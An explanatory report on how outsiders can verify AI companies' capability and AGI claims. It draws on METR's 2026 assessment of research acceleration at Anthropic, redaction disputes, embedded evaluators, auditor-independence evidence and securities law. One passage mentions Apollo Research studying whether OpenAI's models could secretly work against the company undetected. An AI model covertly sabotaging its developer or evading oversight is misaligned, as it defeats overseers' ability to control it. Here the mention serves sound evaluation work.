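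The 2026 assessment went much further. METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because a company whose models help build better models could reach dangerous abilities with little warning. METR did not assess whether Anthropic had AGI, but its work is still the best available example of an outside body checking a capability claim from inside a company, because it had to measure how fast unreleased models were improving and find out why.

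METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. METR saw internal models' benchmark scores, training compute figures, headcounts, staff surveys, teams' code output and the company's spending on running AI agents. It also saw how efficiently Anthropic's training methods turned computing power into ability over time. METR held about 15 interviews, and two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration in model improvement met the team often and collected data for it.

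METR's interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed with Anthropic in advance, but excluded especially sensitive ones. Anthropic also withheld a small amount of relevant information. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore relied on scores that Anthropic had measured.

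This looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, as *Frontier AI Auditing* describes them. METR examined the company as a whole and drew its own conclusions, but Anthropic's employees assembled much of the evidence. They may well have been honest, and the result was not especially favorable to Anthropic's earlier reports, but a higher-level audit would have needed a way to test their honesty.

### Where "twice as fast" comes from

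METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies publicly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI created to combine the results of many benchmarks into one score. Such an index lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks, including an old model that would fail every modern benchmark and a new model that would get full marks on all the old benchmarks.

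METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR describes this as roughly two years of historical progress in one year.

The news coverage quoted several ranges around this number, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Growth of Anthropic's index scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
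| 1.5 to 2.8 times | The 95% confidence interval for that figure |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The estimates METR got when it analysed the benchmarks in other ways |
| 1.4 times | The estimate when METR included models from all developers |
| About 2 times | METR's overall judgement for October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| 1.3 or 3 times | Values for the true acceleration that would not surprise METR |

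The confidence interval accounts for the small number of models and the scatter in their scores. It assumes the method is right, which is why METR also tried other methods. The range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement based on all the evidence, including evidence that readers can't see. METR did not calculate it as a confidence interval, although thezvi labels it a "CI".

The estimate of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with METR's conclusion. It would mean that a year now brings about 17 months of progress at the old rate, instead of 23. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated how good its models were, in which case the company's progress before October 2025 was faster than it looked and 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case scores from other companies give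 a misleading picture of Anthropic's progress and 1.4 may be too low. Outsiders could test the second explanation by giving models from several companies new questions and seeing whose scores fall furthest.

METR's estimate of the acceleration covers "well-specified tasks", which a computer program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have sped up as much. Messy tasks make up most jobs. The index's points are also not a natural unit of ability, as metres are of length, so gaining twice as many points a year doesn't mean that the models become twice as useful each year.

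Above all, METR measured a rate of improvement, and a model can improve quickly while still being well below human level at most kinds of work. To check a claim of AGI, a reviewer with the same access would need to compare the internal models with people, which METR did not set out to do.

### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. One simple reading is that the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so without AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

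METR reached this guess partly by ruling out the most obvious alternative, which was that Anthropic had started to increase its training compute faster than before. More compute usually makes better models, but METR had the figures and said it was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. It thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

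The rest of the case relies heavily on staff reports. In informal Slack polls and interviews, people who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

A 2025 METR experiment, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, shows how wrong such estimates can be. METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Afterwards the programmers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it. This is evidence that people who use a tool every day can be wrong even about whether it helps. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the experiment doesn't show that they slow down Anthropic's staff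 today.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research makes a related complaint about an earlier survey. Redwood wanted to know what question Anthropic had asked its staff and how long they had spent answering. "How much more do you get done?" and "How much longer would this have taken you without AI?" can produce very different numbers. People also use AI for small jobs they would otherwise never have done, and may count them in full.

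Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company's pace might only have doubled. Suppose AI makes half the work on a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The project then takes 54% as long, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. Writing code faster doesn't shorten the time that chips take to run training and experiments.

Output is easier to count than productivity but no easier to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used that figure in several standard economic models of how coding and other work combine. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, although AI often writes at length. Kwa stressed that the conclusion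 was his own, that colleagues at METR disagreed, and that Claude, but no other person, had checked his mathematics.

None of these arguments would be convincing alone, but they are more persuasive together because they have different weaknesses. The interviews don't depend on benchmarks, while the index avoids relying on people's opinions of their own productivity. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely. But the index scores, the surveys and the code counts all came from Anthropic, which could have altered all three if it had wanted to mislead METR.

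### What Anthropic had said before

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

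The public statement was literally accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to fast progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold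 for "dramatic acceleration".

However, Anthropic's August statement described how much AI had sped up its research, while METR's November estimate of a factor of about two covers the whole improvement in pace, from every cause, so the two don't directly contradict each other. If AI accounts for 80% of that improvement, AI alone could still have sped up research by a little under a factor of two. METR's criticism is stronger when it compares the public report with the private one, since both describe the same thing at the same time.

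The estimates in Anthropic's other publications had been moving towards METR's figure. thezvi recalls that, about six weeks before METR's assessment, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report released with the model) estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A system card for one of its Haiku models gave about 1.7. METR's estimate rose to 1.9 once METR included the latest internal models.

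Earlier in the year, in May, METR (2026) had also judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could do it entirely by itself. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and that survey, none of which readers could examine. Nine months later, METR had seen much more of the underlying data and reached a different conclusion about the pace of progress.

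A reviewer of an AGI claim should expect similar gaps between public and private wording. A company could truthfully announce that its model "meets our AGI criteria" while an internal document shows a result barely above the threshold, with a note that the result is probably too high. The reviewer would learn more from reading that document than from running another benchmark.

### What readers of METR's report cannot see

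Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. It could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, explained further in a post on X, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That would worsen the danger METR was investigating.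 He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but described this as a trade-off and said he thought the company had made the right decision. He also said that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions, many of which matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

The concern about giving competitors a roadmap is serious. If Anthropic has found a training method that doubles its pace, a paragraph about it could save a competitor months. But a company could use the same argument to justify hiding almost any evidence of rapid progress, and readers can't tell how much of the missing material would have helped a rival.

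METR responded by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. It also conceded that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. It said the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

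The missing material affects some conclusions more than others. The 1.9 figure and its confidence interval are public, so critics can argue about them, but METR's analysis of bottlenecks is not public. METR says it saw no evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would prevent further progress within twelve months, but that its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers can't judge whether the last change was justified, so they should probably put less weight on this conclusion than on the index result.

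METR's GPT-5 report shows that redactions don't have to do this much damage. When asked about the report, Lucas Sato listed the removed items, including details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, assessors can get saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, depending on the evaluation. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. All of this work concerns safety, and thezvi argues that the access falls short of the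 employee-level access Altman promised in September.

Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Such a rule would matter a great deal in a review of an AGI claim. If an engineer told a reviewer that people had corrected the model's work during a famous demonstration, and the company would not attest to it, the reviewer would need a log or a second source before publishing it.

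### Checking evidence without publishing it

Practical measures can resolve some of the conflict between secrecy and verification. A company can put its most sensitive documents in a secure room, where a reviewer reads them on a computer with no outside connection and leaves without copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest a version in which only some of the audit team see the material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse records that are too sensitive to share directly.

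A secure room protects secrets well, but it doesn't guarantee that the documents in it are complete. Everyone outside still has to trust the people who went in. If the reviewer uses an AI summariser built by the company under review, the reviewer also has to check the summaries against at least some of the originals.

Cryptography can remove some of the need for trust. The simplest tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. Hashing is inexpensive and already available, so a company could publish the hash of its model on the day it announces AGI. Months later, an auditor could calculate the hash again and confirm that the company had supplied the same model for testing.

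A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a calculation was carried out correctly without revealing the data that went into it. In principle, a company could prove that an answer came from the model with the published hash, and that no person or stronger model had intervened, while keeping the weights secret. But producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, so the method has been practical mainly for models much smaller than frontier models. Some chips can instead sign a record of the software they ran, which takes less computing, but the auditor must then trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

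Both methods share a more basic limit. A proof that the model produced a certain answer does not show that the answer was missing from its training data, or reveal any other attempts the company left out. To rule out both problems, an auditor would need a record of everything the chips had done, which is partly why the highest assurance levels are unattainable for now.

Companies can also just publish more of their internal measurements. In November 2026 OpenAI released data on the perplexity of its models over time, which thezvi welcomed as an excellent sign. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each next token (a word or part of one), and the perplexity over N tokens is

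perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options each time. A better model might give each one a probability of 1 in 4 and have a perplexity of 4.

Developers watch this number throughout training, so it gives a long record of progress independent of any benchmark. Outsiders could look for a change of pace in OpenAI's curve like the one METR found in Anthropic's index. They would need to know that OpenAI had used the same text and divided it into tokens the same way throughout, since changing either changes the result, and that it had kept the text out of the training data.

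Perplexity is a poor guide to whether a model is AGI, though. Models that predict text better are usually more capable, but no perplexity value marks the point at which a model can do an accountant's job. Later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems, can make it much more useful while making it worse at predicting ordinary text.

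## Keeping the reviewer independent

A company can give a reviewer excellent access and still influence the verdict. AI companies usually choose their own reviewers, decide what each one may see, and can remove parts of the finished report. Some also pay for the work. Researchers have measured the effects of similar arrangements on pollution auditors, credit-rating agencies and accountants, though the arrangements alone don't prove that a particular review is biased.

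### Choosing and paying the reviewer

A company can get a favourable review without asking for one by choosing a reviewer who already tends to agree with it. OpenAI asked David Gross to form the panel that checked its Yang–Mills proof, for example, and readers can't tell how a panel chosen by someone else would have differed. The White House Accord has a similar weakness, because each company that signed it will apparently choose its own auditor. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

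Organisations that make benchmarks also need money, which AI companies can provide. Five of these companies sponsor ARC-AGI-3, the test on which Astra scored so well. ARC Prize uses their donations to make more and better games, build the software and help researchers use the benchmark. It says the money does not influence its testing or scoring, and that donors must accept the same testing policy as everyone else.

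ARC Prize's conduct supports this, since it declined to call Astra AGI on the day of the launch. Five competing donors are also safer than one, because favouring any of them would annoy the other four. But all five benefit if the benchmark makes AI progress look impressive, and a donor would gain more from a change in the rules than from a change in one score. ARC Prize began reporting scores from a second harness after OpenAI criticised the first one. ARC Prize had good reasons, but its dependence on AI companies for money will make it harder to convince people of that.

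OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark caused more trouble because it was disclosed late. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, disclosed at the same time that OpenAI had paid for it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known about the funding or the access.

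Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that Epoch should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around o3's launch. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI as a check. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems, so this result doesn't prove cheating.

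Held-out problems are an inexpensive protection against this kind of conflict, because a model that has memorised leaked solutions will do much worse on problems it has never seen. They can also make a sponsor's result more convincing. Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath means it failed only one of about 40 problems. If Epoch withheld even ten of the solutions from OpenAI, Astra must have solved at least nine of those without seeing the answers.

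### Needing access to the next model

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it gets free use of their models, and it couldn't do its main job if they stopped giving it access. METR's staff therefore know what they could lose, even if no company threatens them.

In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and led the work on the ten-part definition of AGI, claimed that safety groups fear losing relationships or funding. Hendrycks may also have a conflict of interest, since he has advised Elon Musk's xAI, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. His claim is hard to check, because a group that had softened a report out of fear would probably not admit it.

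METR's record is the best available evidence that a reviewer can criticise a company without being shut out. Anthropic gave METR more access after it criticised the company's February risk report, and METR then criticised the August report too. But groups that lost access, or never got it because the company expected criticism, would have published no reports to compare with METR's.

Fear of losing access could make a reviewer's endorsement much less informative. Suppose an independent reviewer would endorse 90% of true AGI claims and 10% of false ones, the same rates as the company with little to gain in the earlier example. Its endorsement would raise a reader's estimate that a claim is true from 20% to 69%. If fear led it to endorse half of the claims it would otherwise have rejected, it would endorse 95% of true claims and 55% of false ones, and its endorsement would raise the estimate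 only to about 30%.

A rejection from the worried reviewer would be as informative as before. The reviewer would reject 5% of true claims and 45% of false ones, so a rejection would still be nine times as likely for a false claim as for a true one. Readers who suspect that METR depends too much on Anthropic should therefore discount its reassurances but not its criticisms.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. SecureBio may be perfectly candid, but that prospect gives it a more immediate reason to be cautious about criticizing the company.

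Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has even more at stake. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it might accept a later offer, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could be very useful to OpenAI, but it would not be an independent check on an AGI claim.

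### Editing the report

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. This problem is hard to avoid because the same fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence. For example, a reviewer might need to publish how much computing power a model used on a task to show that it had matched an employee at a reasonable cost.

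Anthropic became more flexible during the negotiations, according to NDTV, and announced a system with three levels of access on 15 October.

| Level | Reviewer | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio | Enough for narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None named | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | METR | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Similar to the second level |

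At the upper two levels, reviewers can publicly dispute a redaction as long as they don't reveal what it hides. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it can redact only information in narrow categories defined in advance. The assessment METR published in November seems to have had looser terms, since Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR's next report should show whether the new categories are narrow.

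OpenAI may not ask Apollo Research, another of its assessors, for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but its terms let it ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo could still announce the finding and explain that something was missing, but readers would have little basis for believing the finding. A company could therefore discredit a critical report by redacting the evidence and leaving the conclusion.

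The companies could ask an outside lawyer or retired judge to settle these disputes by reading the disputed passage in private and deciding whether publishing it would help a competitor. This would not make the evidence public, but the company would no longer decide alone what to keep secret.

### How far the companies have kept their promise

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access could help. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but dangerous behaviour can begin much earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Such behaviour can also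 depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

The same reasoning applies to AGI claims, especially those about unreleased models. An embedded evaluator could watch a model fail at office work for months, while a reviewer who arrived the week before the announcement would see only the successful demonstration.

Anthropic has kept much of its promise, but so far only with METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Architecture matters little for checking an AGI claim, but customer data could matter a lot because it may contain the best evidence of how well a model does real work.

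Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition more clearly than the second, because it relies on Anthropic's systems and free use of its models. Accenture, another evaluator Anthropic has engaged, is a harder case because it has a business group that helps other companies adopt Claude and could lose sales if it published a damning review.

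Security specialists disagree about the value of METR's new role. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement "exactly the type of oversight" people have been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's objection applies more to a general safety review than to a review of one AGI claim. Six people could probably check a fixed set of tests on a single model, as long as the company didn't choose the tests.

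Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Krell points out that banks get much larger teams, and the examiners also work for a government that can order a bank to change its behaviour. Even these examiners can become too friendly with the people they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its supervision, and he found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. METR has less power than those examiners and may find it harder to resist the same pressure, so it should probably rotate its staff.

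OpenAI has done less. Under its November agreements, METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run and the access agreed with OpenAI. According to thezvi, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord and does not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The agreements still improve on testing a finished model from outside, and OpenAI calls them a first phase.

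### The planned Standards Authority

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it, Anthropic and Google want a permanent body to set standards for AI models, according to The Straits Times. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* traces the plan to an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July. He wanted the industry to fund a body that would test advanced models before release, with independent experts on its staff and the government in charge. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms.

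FINRA is a private organisation funded by the firms it regulates, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it closely. FINRA must submit its rules to the SEC, usually for approval. The SEC can inspect FINRA, change its rules and overturn its disciplinary decisions. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join, and FINRA can fine its members or expel them from the business. Members of the public, rather than the industry, hold most of its board seats.

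In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar regulator for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering a version in which the new body would report to the SEC. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly advised Trump against it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that how well the body worked would depend on design choices being made at the time.

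The companies then changed the most important of those choices. After a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, they planned by late September to go ahead without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce its standards. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

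FINRA's history shows why supervision matters. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. Quoting in quarters instead kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at their customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police these dealers, but they had a lot of influence over it. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to do so, and it agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

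If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced AGI together while running the Standards Authority, their representatives could help decide what counts as a fair test, and the authority could withdraw certification from an auditor who disagreed with them. Board members with a conflict of interest would normally step aside, but in this case that would exclude the representatives of all three founders. Any endorsement by the authority would add little to the companies' own word, though the press might well report it as independent confirmation.

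No agency would have the SEC's power to step in. Outsiders could still object, but most of the evidence about AGI would be inside the companies, whereas Christie and Schultz made their discovery with public price quotes. The authority would be much more credible if people from outside the industry held most of its board seats and a government agency could inspect its files. In November, experts advising California recommended that the state set the baseline standards itself, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). California has also passed a law to register AI auditors.

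### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, which required factories that might pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as in AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator.

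The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, plants could no longer choose their auditors, and the researchers assigned them at random instead. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, which was higher than the usual rate. Technicians also repeated the readings at a random 20% of the measurement points. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

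Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Many auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more truthful under the new ones, so the false readings did not come from a lack of skill.

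The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. An AI company might react similarly. If it knew it couldn't choose a friendly reviewer, it would have less reason to announce AGI before it had good evidence.

Because the experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, it can't show which mattered most. But all three could work for AGI claims. Developers could pay into a common fund, which would choose reviewers at random and send a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. Reviewers would then no longer depend on the company's goodwill for their next job.

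The main difficulty is that few organisations can review a frontier model. If only four were qualified, each would expect to review the same company often, and the reviewers might hope to work there. Gujarat's plants also had to admit the auditors, whereas AI companies can usually turn a reviewer away. Finally, the technicians in Gujarat could compare their readings with a legal limit. A second team could likewise confirm a model's scores, but it would still need a definition of AGI that the company fixed in advance to compare them with.

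### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but since the 1970s most of the money has come from borrowers. Moody's started charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

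The consequences were much worse in the 2000s, when banks asked the agencies to rate complicated securities made from mortgages. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies' poor models of the housing market contributed to this, but so did the way the agencies were paid. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous one, so an agency could lose business by being careful.

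An AI company could consult reviewers until one endorsed its claim, just as it could choose a definition that its system meets. If it consulted four reviewers who each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly endorsing the claim, it would have a 34% chance of getting at least one false endorsement. The company should therefore name every reviewer it approached, as a consortium should.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, much as the researchers had assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC never created the board, so borrowers still choose and pay the agencies.

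Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Under the act, independent directors must hire the auditor, and the partner in charge of the audit must change every five years. Under a comparable rule for AI, Accenture could not both review Anthropic's models and earn money by helping companies use them.

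The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and reports to the SEC. Companies fund it through a compulsory fee, so they can't withhold money from an inspector they dislike. Some foreign governments did not let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could compare these firms with foreign firms that were open to inspection. The firms open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. This suggests that inspecting auditors makes them more candid even if their clients still pay them.

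Inspection hasn't solved the problem. In 2023 the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it examined, though it deliberately looks for risky ones, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, and between 2015 and 2017 its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine and used them to improve the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

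A reviewer of an AGI claim would have similar secrets, including the hidden test questions and the list of tests it planned to repeat. An AI company could learn them by hiring one of the reviewer's employees. The reviewer should ask its staff to agree not to join the company for a year or two after the review. It should also write new questions if anyone leaves early.

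## What the law makes companies disclose

No law in the United States or the European Union appears to require a company to prove that its system is AGI, or to disclose that it has built AGI. But a company can get into legal trouble for lying about it, especially if the claim helped to sell shares or a product. Newer AI laws deal mainly with catastrophic risk and contain little about exaggerated claims of ability.

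### Statements to investors

US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The main rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, also covers companies that have never listed their shares, such as Theranos. In 2018 the SEC accused Theranos of raising more than $700 million by exaggerating what its blood-testing machine could do, while running most patients' tests on other manufacturers' machines. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it told investors that its model worked alone while people were secretly correcting the answers.

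An investor who sues under this rule has to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The statement must also be definite enough to be false. Courts call vague praise "puffery" and assume that no reasonable investor relies on it. "Our most exciting model yet" is puffery, whereas "our model completed 90% of these bookkeeping tasks without help" is a factual claim. Without a definition, "AGI has arrived" is closer to puffery. Jensen Huang runs a listed company, so his posts can create liability, but a shareholder would struggle to say what would have made that one false.

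Greg Brockman said only that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), an opinion can still mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out facts that undermine its basis. If Brockman had seen internal tests in which Astra failed at most office jobs (there is no evidence that he had), even a sincere statement of belief could mislead investors if he didn't mention the tests. A plaintiff would still have to connect a remark at a product briefing with a sale of shares.

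Forecasts get more protection under a 1995 law, which generally prevents investors from suing over a forecast that came with meaningful warnings, or one that the speaker didn't know was false. The law could protect "We expect to have AGI by 2028" but not "we have AGI", which describes the present. This safe harbour covers only companies that already file public reports, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. OpenAI therefore can't use it while it remains private, though even without it, judges sometimes dismiss suits over forecasts that came with specific warnings.

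A company can usually stay silent. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had falsely denied being in merger talks, and shareholders who sold after the denials sued. The Supreme Court let the case continue, but said that "no comment" would not have been misleading. A company that secretly had AGI could likewise refuse to discuss it, but if it denied having AGI, shareholders who then sold too cheaply could sue.

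US authorities have already taken action against companies and executives for "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 in penalties. The SEC found that Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in an AI system that predicted successful investments. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its software for taking drive-through orders, which needed human help with most orders. In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with raising more than $40 million by falsely claiming that its AI completed purchases that workers in the Philippines were making by hand.

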